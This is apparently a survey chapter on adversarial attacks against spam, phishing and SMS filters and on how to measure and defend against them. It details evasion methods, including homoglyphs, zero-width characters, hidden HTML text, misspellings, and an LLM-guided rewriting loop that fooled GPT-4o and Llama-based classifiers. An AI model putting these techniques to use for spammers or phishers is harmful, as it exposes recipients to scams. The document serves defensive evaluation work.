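Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) made the broadest comparison on email in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*. They trained six neural classifiers on each of three public collections (SpamAssassin, Enron and TREC 2007). The classifiers were an LSTM, an LSTM with attention, a dense network that connects every position in the message to the next layer, a convolutional network (CNN) that detects short patterns of words, a small Transformer and DistilBERT.

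Hotoğlu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing words. The first was scoring by replacement. The second, which they call spam weights, gives each word to the LSTM by itself and records the spam probability. The third uses an attention layer's values, which determine how much each word contributes to the result. They describe all their attacks as black-box, but an outsider usually can't read a filter's attention values and would have to take them from a substitute model.

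Turning 3% of the words in the Enron collection into unknown words cut the LSTM's accuracy from 98.56% to 55.38% when the words were chosen by spam weights. Accuracy fell only to 82.47% when they were chosen by replacement scoring, and to 86.67% when they were chosen by attention values. Spam and ham each made up about half of the test mail, so a classifier that misjudged all of one class and none of the other would be about 50% accurate.

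Spam weights may have worked better because a word that looks like spam by itself gets a high value even if several similar words appear beside it. They were also faster because the program scores each word once and reuses the result for every message. Scoring the words this way took less than a minute, compared with hours for scoring by replacement.

The next table gives the accuracy of all six classifiers on Enron after changes to words chosen by spam weights.

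| Classifier | Unaltered | Words made unknown | Letters inserted | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 55.38% | 64.43% | 96.34% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 76.32% | 79.88% | 97.42% |
| Dense network | 98.40% | 81.08% | 79.36% | 96.83% |
| CNN | 98.90% | 88.82% | 77.11% | 97.14% |
| Transformer | 97.17% | 85.60% | 85.41% | 96.57% |
| DistilBERT | 97.31% | 55.38% | 63.67% | 93.82% |

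A sender cannot directly make a word unknown to the classifier. Doing so in a test shows how the classifier would behave without the word, which the reader might still need. Inserting letters is closer to a real attack, but the test inserted letters equal to 30% of the word's length, which turned "localhost" into "loscahblhost". Few recipients would read an advertisement written like that. Hotoğlu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can alter too many words in one email to be practical, and that it is hard to check whether the result still works as spam.

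The small effect of synonyms is weak evidence that the classifiers resist rewording. The program left many of the chosen words unchanged because its dictionary had no synonyms for them. Unlike TextFooler, it also didn't search for the most damaging synonym in each message. Reports of synonym attacks should include the share of selected words that the program replaced.

The preprint's counts of false positives and false negatives are easy to misread, because its text calls spam labelled as ham a false positive, the reverse of the usual meaning. The journal version (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2026) reports that changing words and adding sentences markedly increase false negatives. Accuracy is the same under either definition. The preprint's results for added sentences have a further problem, because it lists identical counts for the dense network under one attack and DistilBERT under another.

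The results for the other two collections were broadly similar. The attacks did less damage on TREC 2007, but Hotoğlu and colleagues had altered only 0.3% of the words in that much larger collection. The weaker effect therefore doesn't show that training on more mail makes a filter more robust.

### Changes that carry over to another filter

In a transfer attack, the sender can run any of these searches on the substitute filter. The result carries over to the target filter when both rely on the same words, which is likely if they learned from similar mail. The Enron experiment is a partial example, because Hotoğlu and colleagues chose the words using only the LSTM, yet altering them also lowered the accuracy of the other five classifiers, and DistilBERT's fell as far as the LSTM's.

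To test transfer, Gao and colleagues altered texts to fool one LSTM, then gave the same texts to others, some of which used different word vectors. The other classifiers' accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%. Li and colleagues also found that texts altered to fool their own classifiers could fool commercial services. Their test was closer to a real sender's position because they didn't know how the companies had trained their models.

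The six Enron classifiers all learned from the same messages, which gave the attack an advantage few senders would have. The magic word attack showed that the words that work best depend heavily on the training mail. A tester who trains the substitute on the filter's own mail therefore imitates an insider. To imitate an outsider, the tester should train it on public mail or on messages from a different organisation.

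The real filter may still block a message that barely passes the substitute. The tester can continue the search until the substitute gives the message a much lower score, but this requires more changes. Trying several margins below the threshold is worthwhile because a heavily altered message may be less convincing to its recipient.

The reported success rate depends on which messages are in the denominator. Suppose the real filter blocks 100 unaltered messages, the search gets 60 of them past the substitute, and 30 of those then pass the real filter. The attack success rate is 30%, but counting only the messages that fooled the substitute gives 50%. The 30% figure estimates the sender's chances from the start, and the 50% figure shows how similar the two classifiers' weaknesses are.

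### Search guided by language models

Text written by a language model can mislead a classifier trained on older email without a search. Hotoğlu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 500 spam and 500 legitimate emails, then tested them on the six classifiers trained on Enron mail. DistilBERT labelled 71% correctly, but the other five labelled 32% to 46% correctly, which is worse than guessing. The Enron mail was decades old, so differences in style and subject probably contributed to the errors.

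Language models can also direct the search. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, used one model to explain why the target had blocked a message, a second to turn the explanation into instructions and a third to rewrite the message. Another model compared the rewrite's meaning with the original's. If the target still blocked the message or its meaning had changed too much, the models tried again with that feedback, for up to eight rounds. A shorter version left out the explanation and the tailored instructions.

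This search has the same four parts as the older ones, but it can rearrange whole sentences and needs only the target's verdict. The targets were Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, two general language models that classified messages according to written instructions. In the main tests, the target model also rewrote the messages. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Messages | Full search, Llama | Short search, Llama | Full search, GPT-4o | Short search, GPT-4o |
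|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message spam | 64% | 74% | 52% | 25% |
| Second spam collection | 61% | 75% | 47% | 44% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 99% | 90% | 97% | 92% |
| Toxic comments | 86% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

An earlier method that added typos, swapped synonyms or paraphrased the text without adapting to the target succeeded at most about 1% of the time. The new method fooled many targets on its first attempt, so feedback wasn't the only reason for the difference.

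The attacker didn't need to use the same model as the filter. When GPT-4o did the rewriting and Llama-3-70B was the target, the full search succeeded on 53% of the text-message spam and 48% of the second collection. Between 82% and 99% of the rewrites that fooled one of the original targets also fooled a third classifier. But that classifier had missed about 10% of the unaltered spam, so a few of these messages might have passed it anyway.

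With GPT-4o, the full search cost an average of 7 cents per message and the short one 1.5 cents. At the success rates for text-message spam, that is about 14 cents and 6 cents per successful rewrite. A bulk spammer could send one rewrite to many people, so the cost would be negligible. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at both rewriting spam and detecting the rewrites, so testers should repeat the search with current models on both sides.

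The success rates probably exaggerate how many useful messages a spammer would get. Sultana and colleagues found that the rewriting often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Many of the short search's successful rewrites against Llama-3-70B were much shorter than the originals and kept only fragments of them, yet the model that checked meaning still accepted them. A spammer could put the link back by hand, but the filter might then block the message. Testers should restore the original link and contact details in every successful rewrite and run it through the filter again before counting it.

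Abusive posts have a similar problem. The rewritten versions tended to be less aggressive and to avoid slang that triggers toxicity classifiers. If readers no longer find the new version abusive, the filter was right to let it through.

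## Measuring how well a filter holds up

After a search, the tester has a set of altered messages that passed the filter. To judge the filter from them, the tester also needs to know how many messages it blocked before any were altered, how much legitimate mail it blocks, and whether a recipient could still understand the messages that passed.

### The figures to report

The tester first sets the threshold on unaltered ham so that the filter blocks an agreed share of it, say 1%. With the threshold fixed, the tester measures detection on the original spam and again on the altered spam:

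detection rate = spam blocked / all spam

The attack success rate has a smaller denominator, because a sender has no reason to alter a message that already passes:

attack success rate = blocked messages that pass after alteration / messages blocked before alteration

Suppose a filter receives 1,000 spam and 1,000 ham messages and blocks 950 of the spam and 10 of the ham. An adversarial search then gets 380 of the 950 blocked spam messages past the filter, but readers find that only 285 of those 380 still convey the offer. In the last column, the other 95 are counted as failed attacks.

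| | Before attack | After attack | After attack, readable only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam stopped | 950 | 570 | 665 |
| Spam delivered | 50 | 430 | 335 |
| Ham blocked | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 57% | 66.5% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Attack success rate | n/a | 40% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 97% | 78% | 82.75% |

The 30% may be slightly low, because the search stopped at the first version that passed and might have found a readable one if it had continued.

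Suppose the operator retrains the filter, and it blocks 800 of the altered messages instead of 570, but also 60 ham messages instead of 10. It may just have become stricter. To check, the tester has to raise the threshold until the filter again blocks only 10 ham messages, then count how many altered messages it still blocks. If it blocks 600, most of the apparent gain came from strictness.

If a filter blocks 10 of 1,000 legitimate messages in a test, its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. An operator who can tolerate only one blocked legitimate message in 1,000 needs to test the filter on tens of thousands of them.

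Equal numbers of spam and ham make a filter's verdicts look more trustworthy than they will be in a mail stream with little spam. If p is the share of messages that are spam, D the detection rate and F the false positive rate, the share of blocked messages that really are spam is:

precision = D × p / [D × p + F × (1 − p)]

Salman and colleagues calculated how precision varies with the share of spam for an SMS classifier that catches 98.66% of spam and wrongly flags 0.82% of legitimate messages. Its precision is 99.2% when half the messages are spam, but 86.4% when only 5% are, so in the second case about one blocked message in seven is legitimate.

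Two more figures, the number of queries and the share of text changed, describe the sender's effort. For queries, it is more informative to report the success rate within several budgets, such as 10, 1,000 and 50,000, than an average, and to include the queries spent on failed searches. The share of text changed should specify words or letters, because altering one letter in "Cheap mortgage now" changes a third of the words but only one of the 16 letters.

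### Success counted on the wrong messages

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tested DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack, against five classifiers on about 500 emails. One was k-nearest neighbours, which labels an email based on the most similar emails in its training data. It misclassified 260 of 499 emails before the attack. The attack then made it misclassify 90 of the other 239, a success rate of 38%. Counting the 260 existing errors as successes would have raised the rate to 70%.

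Even the correct success rate is misleading by itself. Logistic regression misjudged only 55 of 498 emails before the attack, which then flipped 431 of the remaining 443, or 97%. Anyone who compared only the two success rates would choose the other classifier, which was wrong about more than half of the unaltered mail. A report has to give detection before and after the attack alongside the success rate.

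In the same experiment, the researchers also tested a defence without adapting the attack to it. They cleaned the 431 emails that had fooled logistic regression and classified them again. The classifier got 406 right, and the attack's reported success rate dropped from 97% to 6%. As with Lowd and Meek's retrained filters, the alterations were made before the defence was added, so the 6% measures only how well cleaning undoes those alterations. To find out whether new ones would get through, the tester has to rerun the search with the cleaning step in place.

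### The 2026 study of SMS filters

Salman and colleagues tested filters that phone users can install or download. Their collection held about 67,000 text messages from 2012 to 2024, of which they set aside 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages for testing. They used a new SIM card to send messages to three phone apps, so that the sender's reputation couldn't affect the verdict. They also tested three online services, 11 models from the sharing site Hugging Face and seven classifiers they trained themselves.

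Every ready-made filter missed at least 8% of the unaltered spam. Accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes. Two of the online services, OOPSpam and Plino, had similar accuracy (64% and 60%), but OOPSpam caught 31% of the spam and blocked 0.5% of the legitimate messages, while Plino caught 83% of the spam and blocked 65% of the legitimate messages.

The researchers then altered a separate sample of spam in nine ways, six visible and three invisible. The table shows the share of spam that each of the three apps and two of the researchers' own classifiers detected under four of these alterations. The second column comes from the main test.

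| Filter | Ham blocked | Unaltered spam | Space in word | Word replaced | Invisible characters | Homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo (app) | 4.1% | 89.6% | 47.3% | 72.5% | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| SMS Shield (app) | 7.9% | 78.5% | 51.4% | 68.6% | 45.2% | 42.7% |
| VeroSMS (app) | 13.0% | 79.3% | 54.8% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 40.4% |
| BERT | 0.3% | 99.0% | 94.1% | 97.2% | 94.9% | 41.3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.3% | 76.8% | 12.5% | 13.5% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

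Adding spaces hurt the apps almost as much as inserting invisible characters. Mezo's drop from 89.6% to 47.3% implies an attack success rate of about 47%, assuming that no message it had missed became detectable. VeroSMS did slightly better than the other apps against added spaces, but it also blocked the most legitimate messages, so the comparison isn't at a fixed false positive rate. BERT and the support vector machine blocked the same share of legitimate messages, so they are easier to compare. BERT was far more robust to everything except homoglyphs.

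Training on altered messages closed that gap. BERT detected 99.5% of the homoglyph messages after training on all the types of alteration, and 79.7% after training only on inserted letters and invisible characters. In both cases, the researchers reused altered messages they had made earlier instead of searching for new ones. They also tried blocking any message that at least one of several classifiers classified as spam. With three of their own classifiers, this caught 83.4% of the homoglyph messages and blocked 2.9% of the ham. With seven, it caught 85.0% and blocked 11.4%.

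Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. One downloaded model detected 68% of the spam in the main test but 99.7% of the unaltered spam in the attack test, too large a difference for two random samples of the same messages. The study gives the attack sample as 300 messages, but a score of 99.74% is impossible with 300 and matches 391 out of 392. Printing the counts beside the percentages would have exposed such problems. The large drops in the apps' scores are too consistent to dismiss, though they come from one SIM card in one country. Differences of a few points between filters deserve little weight.

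### A word-count model and DistilBERT on phishing mail

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, asked whether a neural classifier withstands altered phishing emails better than a simple one. They trained logistic regression on weighted counts of words and word pairs, and DistilBERT on the text itself, using 82,255 emails from six public collections. (DistilBERT saw 50,000 of the 65,804 training emails because of hardware limits.)

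The altered emails came from Gholampour and Verma (2023), *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection Models*. Their set has 163 phishing and 112 legitimate emails, altered with TextFooler, DeepWordBug, PWWS (which swaps in dictionary synonyms) and BAE (which has a language model suggest replacements). Gholampour and Verma also supplied 5,000 computer-generated phishing emails.

| | Word counts | DistilBERT |
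|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test mail | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Generated phishing detected | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on the altered set | 64.0% | 63.6% |
| Altered phishing detected | 142 of 163 (87%) | 148 of 163 (91%) |
| Legitimate mail delivered, altered set | 34 of 112 (30%) | 27 of 112 (24%) |

Neither model held up better overall. Their accuracy on the altered set differed by one email. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 59%. DistilBERT caught six more phishing emails and blocked seven more legitimate ones, which is what a slightly lower blocking threshold would produce. Comparing the models at the same false positive rate would have shown whether they differed in more than their thresholds.

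The models still caught most of the phishing emails, and the drop in accuracy came mainly from new mistakes on legitimate mail. Ahmed and Pourmoafi warn that such errors could overwhelm a security team with false alarms, and give the example of an organisation that receives 49,000 legitimate emails a day. At the error rates for the altered set, the models would block at least 34,000 of them. But the 112 legitimate emails in that set had apparently gone through the same attacks as the phishing emails, and people who send ordinary mail don't disguise it. At the error rates for ordinary test mail, the word-count model would block about 770 legitimate emails a day and DistilBERT about 330.

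A set of 275 emails is large enough to show that chance can't explain the fall in legitimate mail delivered, from over 98% to 30% or less. It is too small to show which of two similar models is more accurate. DistilBERT and the word-count model disagreed on 49 emails, and DistilBERT was right on 24 of them and the word-count model on 25. The split would have to reach about 32 to 17, a gap of 5 percentage points in accuracy, before it was unlikely to be due to chance. The set is also too small to compare the four attacks reliably.

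The test has two problems that more emails of the same kind would not solve. First, the ordinary test mail came from the six training collections and the altered mail came from elsewhere, so the 35-point fall combines the effect of the attacks with the effect of unfamiliar mail. Scoring the 275 emails before they were altered would have separated the two effects. Second, the alterations date from 2023, so nobody had tuned them against these models. A sender who could query either model might do much better.

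### Old collections of mail

Testing a filter on familiar mail can make it look more robust than it is. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) attacked BERT classifiers while seeing only their decisions. On two old spam collections, Enron and SpamAssassin, BERT was more than 99% accurate, and the best attacks succeeded on only 6.5% and 2.2% of messages, respectively. On hateful and offensive tweets, the best attack succeeded 85% of the time.

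The way the Enron collection was put together may explain this, though spam could also be hard to disguise. The collection's legitimate mail comes from employees of one company and its spam from separate collections, so a classifier can learn to recognise the company's mail. Misspelling "mortgage" in an advertisement doesn't make it look like an Enron employee's email. Hotoğlu and colleagues did far more damage on the same collection with heavier changes. Still, a low attack success rate on Enron mail is weak evidence of how well a filter would hold up on the general public's mail.

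Operators can guard against this by testing on recent messages from a source not used in training. Salman and colleagues' BERT classifier caught 910 of 913 scam texts published in 2024. That collection contained no legitimate messages, so the test could not measure false positives.

### Must the reader fail to notice?

Many researchers count an attack as successful only if people wouldn't easily notice the change. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary but relies on automatic measures because asking people is slow and expensive. The requirement comes from work on images, where an attacker can alter pixels invisibly. For text, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes changes that keep the text looking the same, such as swapping in a homoglyph, from changes that keep its meaning, such as swapping in a synonym. Some such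 limit is useful because otherwise an attack could count as successful after deleting the sales pitch.

Chen and colleagues think the requirement is mistaken for security research. Someone posting abuse wants to get past the filter and be understood, and has no reason to hide that they typed a word strangely. They rank evading the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries above making small changes and keeping the wording natural. Their attack imitates such people by inserting spaces or symbols, misspelling words and adding a few harmless words. Human judges scored from 0 to 2 how well toxic messages kept their harmful meaning after the attack.

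| Attack | Success on hateful or offensive tweets | Average queries | Meaning kept, toxic messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 10.4% | 78 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack, words suggested by BERT | 56.8% | 139 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | 56.4% | 21 | 1.45 |
| Chen and colleagues' simple rules | 72.4% | 19 | 1.98 |

The methods designed to produce the most natural sentences distorted the insult's meaning the most. In one example, PWWS changed "place" to "topographic" and "toaster" to "wassailer". Methods that used obvious misspellings left the meaning almost intact.

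Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2024) argue in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* that a phishing email can evade the filter and still fail to fool its recipient, because people learn to look for errors.

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people reviews altered by nine word-replacement attacks. Readers misjudged whether the review was positive or negative for 28% of the altered reviews and 11% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 points. Readers correctly judged 86% of the reviews altered by TextFooler, close to the 89% for originals, but only 55% of those altered by BAE, barely better than guessing. An automatic similarity check had approved many of these texts. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in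 Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues also found such checks too lenient in two synonym attacks, including TextFooler.

It is less clear how often readers notice the changes. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, readers suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals, a difference of 39 points. Tonni and colleagues had readers rate sentences from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered). Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the unaltered ones, and a 2 or more to 71% and 61%. The suspicion rate therefore depends heavily on the cut-off, but the difference between altered and unaltered sentences was about 10 points at both cut-offs, much smaller than in the earlier study. The two studies used different questions and mostly different attacks, which may explain why their results differ.

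These readers were judging film and service reviews, and nobody was asking them for money. Such suspicion matters for phishing, where the recipient has to trust the sender, but hardly matters for abuse. Chen and colleagues are right that not every test should require attacks to be invisible, but a phishing test that ignores suspicion will overstate the danger.

The question testers ask readers should therefore match the attacker's goal. For spam, they can ask what the sender is offering and how to reply; for abuse, whether the target would feel insulted; and for phishing, whether the reader would follow the instruction. Each reader should see only one version of a message, with unaltered messages mixed in as a baseline. Each message needs more than one reader because readers often disagree. When Tonni and colleagues showed 315 sentences to three people each, all three gave the same score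 to only 43.

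## Cleaning the text before it is classified

Cleaning gives the classifier text that is closer to what the recipient reads. Before the tokeniser runs, a program copies the message and converts the copy to standard characters and spelling. The recipient still gets the original, so a cleaning mistake can only affect the verdict. Cleaning can't undo attacks that add good words in plain view or substitute synonyms, because those words are already spelled correctly.

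### One message through six steps

Suppose a sender mails this line of HTML to the invented filter:

`Cheap ｍorrt&#8203;g&#1072;ge now <span style="display:none">Eugene Oregon</span>`

The recipient sees "Cheap morrtgage now". The line contains five disguises. The "m" is a full-width letter, made for use beside Chinese or Japanese characters, and the "r" is doubled. `&#8203;` is the HTML code for a zero-width space, and `&#1072;` is the code for the Cyrillic "а". A style setting hides two good words. In the table, letters printed as themselves are ordinary Latin letters.

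| Step | Characters in the altered word | Message score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decode the HTML | U+FF4D o r r t U+200B g U+0430 g e | −1.0 |
| 2. Remove text the reader can't see | U+FF4D o r r t U+200B g U+0430 g e | 1.0 |
| 3. Remove invisible characters | U+FF4D o r r t g U+0430 g e | 1.0 |
| 4. Apply the normal form NFKC | U+006D o r r t g U+0430 g e | 1.0 |
| 5. Map look-alikes | U+006D o r r t g U+0061 g e | 1.0 |
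| 6. Correct the spelling | U+006D o r t g U+0061 g e | 2.5 |

If cleaning stopped at any stage before the last, the message would pass the filter, because a word that still has one wrong letter is not in the table of weights.

Decoding comes first because `&#1072;` is seven ordinary characters until it is decoded. Unicode normalisation doesn't change such codes, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization*, and neither would a look-alike table. The filter has to find hidden text while it still has the styling, because plain text doesn't show which words the sender hid. Spelling correction comes last because correctors accept only small differences. After step 1 the word is four edits away from "mortgage", too many for a corrector with a limit of two, but after step 5 it is only one edit away.

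The order of steps 4 and 5 can change the result. Unicode's look-alike list maps the old long s (ſ) to f because it looks like one, while NFKC turns it into s, the letter it stands for. The blogger paultendo counted such conflicts in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of AI-written text, maps look-alikes first, using a table that also covers full-width and decorative letters, and then strips accents. With this order, if the table has no entry for ӑ, a Cyrillic а with an accent, stripping the accent leaves a Cyrillic а that no later step will map.

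### Hidden text and invisible characters

Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* recommends sanitising the HTML when a message arrives, so that hidden text never reaches the classifier. The simplest sanitiser works from a list of settings that hide text, such as a font size of zero, and deletes any element that uses one, but it would miss the one-pixel font in the PayPal scam. A more thorough sanitiser lays out the page as a mail program would and keeps only the visible text, which takes more computation.

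Removing hidden text can also delete words that people read. A preheader, the preview text shown in the inbox, is often hidden in the email itself, so the filter should extract it separately. If the sanitiser checks only the desktop layout, a sender can put the sales pitch in text that appears only on phones, and the sanitiser will delete it before the message is classified.

Removing zero-width characters works very well on English. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested cleaning on detectors of AI-written text, and its cleaning program exactly restored 97% of the documents that contained zero-width characters. In the other 3%, NFKC also changed characters that were in the original. One detector wrongly flagged 98.5% of human-written documents containing zero-width characters before cleaning and 1.0% after.

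Other languages need some of these characters. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard 39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with the zero-width character U+200C and "names of" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" needs the same character, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a joiner, U+200D. That joiner also combines emoji, so deleting it splits a picture of a woman at a computer into a woman and a laptop. *DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes all such characters, which is reasonable for English but not for a filter with Persian-speaking users. A safer rule deletes them between Latin letters and keeps joiners where the script requires them. The standard lists those contexts, though the list was written for names such as usernames and web addresses.

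The filter has to apply some control characters before removing them. If it deletes the reordering control in front of "egagtrom" without applying it, the word stays backwards. If it deletes a backspace but not the letter before it, the text reads "mortxgage" instead of "mortgage".

### What NFKC changes and what it leaves

Unicode has four normalization forms. NFC, the mildest in common use, picks one encoding for a character that can be stored in several ways, such as é, which can be a single character or an e followed by an accent. NFKC also removes differences of style, turning the full-width ｍ into m, the joined ﬁ into f and i, and a superscript 5 into an ordinary 5.

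NFKC doesn't change the Cyrillic а because it is a different letter, not another style of the Latin one. In *5 keystrokes that defeat a privacy filter*, Bischoff gives the example of an email address in which NFKC repairs a full-width @ but not a Cyrillic а. Bischoff, who writes for the email security company Mimecast, also shows a phishing subject line in which "INV", for invoice, starts with a lower-case L instead of a capital I. NFKC doesn't change the L either, because both letters are Latin.

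The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, because it removes some distinctions that carry meaning. An interest rate of 5¼% becomes 51⁄4%, and 2⁵ becomes 25. A classifier of whole messages can usually tolerate such errors, but a rule that looks for suspicious interest rates should run on the text as it was before normalization.

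### Look-alikes and skeletons

Unicode Technical Standard 39 compares strings by their "skeletons". To compute one, a program:

1. puts the characters in the order in which they appear on screen;
2. splits accented characters into a letter and an accent;
3. deletes characters that are normally invisible;
4. replaces each remaining character with the representative of its group of look-alikes;
5. splits accented characters again, in case the replacements introduced any.

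Two strings are confusable if their skeletons match. "Paypal" spelled with two Cyrillic letters has the same skeleton as the real name. The version that scammers used in 2000, with a capital I in place of the l, also has that skeleton, because capital I, lower-case l and the digit 1 belong to the same group.

A skeleton is meant only for comparison, and the Unicode Consortium warns that it may change between versions of the standard. The list replaces "m" with "rn", so the skeleton of an unaltered "mortgage" is "rnortgage", a word no classifier has learned. A filter can instead store the skeletons of brand names and common spam words. When the skeleton of a word in a message matches one of these, the filter gives the classifier the normal spelling.

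Otherwise the operator needs a table that maps look-alikes to ordinary letters, and a longer table isn't always better. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Unicode's full list replaced 98.0% of the substituted characters, and a table of 47 pairs replaced 61.8%. Yet the short table restored detection to 86–104% of its original level, depending on the detector, and the full list restored it to 80–105%. The full list also changed 15% of the unaltered documents and increased false alarms in four of the nine detectors, while the short table changed 3% and increased false alarms in none. But the short table's pairs matched the attack in the test, and a real sender can choose characters that the table lacks.

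Mapping look-alike characters to Latin letters does the most damage to real Cyrillic text. The Russian word сор, meaning "litter", becomes the English "cop". Using the full list of look-alikes also makes product codes such as "X10" and "XIO" identical. Restricting the mapping to words that mix alphabets protects Russian text and most codes, but it misses words spelled entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes, such as ѕсоре for "scope". A filter can treat such a word as suspicious when the surrounding text is in English.

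### Repairing misspelled words

Correcting spelling is harder because the program has to predict the intended word. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to do this before the text reached a classifier. The network received each word's first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, so swapping two inner letters had no effect. It also used the rest of the sentence to predict the word.

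They tested it on a BERT model that labelled movie reviews as positive or negative. The attack searched for the most damaging changes to one or two inner letters per review.

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on altered reviews | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spelling corrector | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recogniser with a larger backup | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
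| Word recogniser with a neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The last two rows differ in how they treat words the recogniser doesn't know. One passes them to a backup recogniser with a larger vocabulary, and the other replaces them all with the neutral word "a". The backup got fewer words wrong (6.9% compared with 10.6%), but the neutral word resisted the attack slightly better. Pruthi and colleagues explain that an attacker can exploit every different output a misspelling produces, and using the neutral word leaves fewer different outputs.

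That design suits movie reviews better than spam, because a sender who disguises "mortgage" beyond recognition wants the filter to miss the word, and replacing it with "a" removes it. The method also replaced some correctly spelled names. In a test of whether two sentences meant the same thing, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%.

Real scam emails pose a different problem because senders often alter many letters at once. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*, collected emails that people had reported to a website about Bitcoin fraud. They tested five ways of restoring the disguised letters in 26,591 sentences from those emails and in another 298,989 sentences that they had altered with software. The table shows the share of words restored correctly.

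| Method | Real disguises | Software-made disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike table | 55% | 34% |
| Image recognition, one character at a time | 65% | 32% |
| Spelling corrector | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 50% |
| Character-level BERT, trained for the task | 99.8% | 95% |

The trained model learned from 60% of the same collection. Scammers reuse their texts, so it had probably seen sentences similar to many of those in the test and might do worse on a new campaign. The measure compares words position by position and can count everything after a missing word as wrong, which partly explains the score for GPT-4o mini, now an old model. When Lee and colleagues ignored position, GPT-4o mini scored slightly higher than the spelling corrector on the real emails. But its mistakes were more dangerous. It changed a threat to delete everything the scammer had "got about you" into "i will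 let you know about what you". A filter that uses a language model to repair text should check that the model hasn't rewritten the message.

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (October 2025) describes the phishing filter that cleans its text most heavily in the published tests. Basic cleaning puts the text in lower case, removes numbers, symbols and common words, replaces links with a placeholder and translates foreign-language mail into English. The filter then applies a spelling corrector limited to two edits per word and a program that splits words run together, such as "travelagency".

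With basic cleaning alone, four of the five types of classifier recognised only 16% to 18% of the phishing emails that had fooled them with DeepWordBug's misspellings. With the two extra steps, the same four recognised 47% to 94%. Logistic regression improved the most, from 15.8% to 94.2%, but it recognised only 56% of the emails altered by TextBugger, which changed more than half the words. None of these alterations had been tuned to get past the corrector.

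Training on corrected text may have made some classifiers more vulnerable. Without the corrector in place, DeepWordBug fooled the small neural network trained on corrected text 95% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained after only basic cleaning. If a sender finds a misspelling the corrector can't fix, the classifier behind it may be easier to fool.

The extra steps also made some classifiers perform worse on ordinary mail. The researchers tested 15 combinations of classifier and word features on unaltered emails from a later period than the training mail. F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, rose in nine combinations and fell in six. The best combination's F1 fell from 86.64% to 84.39% because it blocked about 1,240 of the 22,458 legitimate emails instead of 800, although it caught about 140 more of the 4,491 phishing emails. Operators should therefore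 test spelling correction on current legitimate mail before adopting it, but removing zero-width characters from English text carries little risk.

### Keeping the raw text as evidence

A filter that discards the original text after cleaning loses useful evidence. Legitimate senders rarely put a zero-width space and a Cyrillic letter inside "mortgage". In the worked example, cleaning raises the score from −1.0 to 2.5, whereas it would barely change the score of an ordinary message. The filter can give its classifier this difference as an extra feature, or count each type of repair separately. *Attacking Only Half the Data* describes a 2025 detector by Sai Teja and colleagues that uses the difference between raw and cleaned text in this way.

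The difference doesn't prove an attack, since even the short look-alike table changed 3% of ordinary documents. A Cyrillic letter in an English word should count for much more than a joined ﬁ, which some typesetting programs insert automatically.

The training data should also keep its raw form. An earlier version of *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned both its training texts and the texts it classified. The current version cleans only the texts it classifies, because cleaning the training texts had removed the altered examples that the detector could learn from.

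### Reading the message as an image

A filter can also render the message as an image and extract the words with optical character recognition (OCR). This removes most text that the reader can't see, without needing a list of the style settings that hide it, and puts reordered words back in reading order. It also lets the filter read a pitch that the sender put inside an image. An OCR program set to read English will usually return a Latin letter for a Cyrillic look-alike. But "morrtgage" is still misspelled in the image, so the filter still needs the spelling step.

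The OCR program in the *BitAbuse* test scored low because it read each character in isolation, which turned "started" into "stqrtad". Programs that read whole lines can use the neighbouring letters and may do better, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

Rendering every message as an image and reading the text from it takes far more computing than looking up characters in a table. The image also depends on the mail program and the width of the screen. If the filter downloads remote images, the sender may learn that the address is active, but if it doesn't, it can't read any text they contain.

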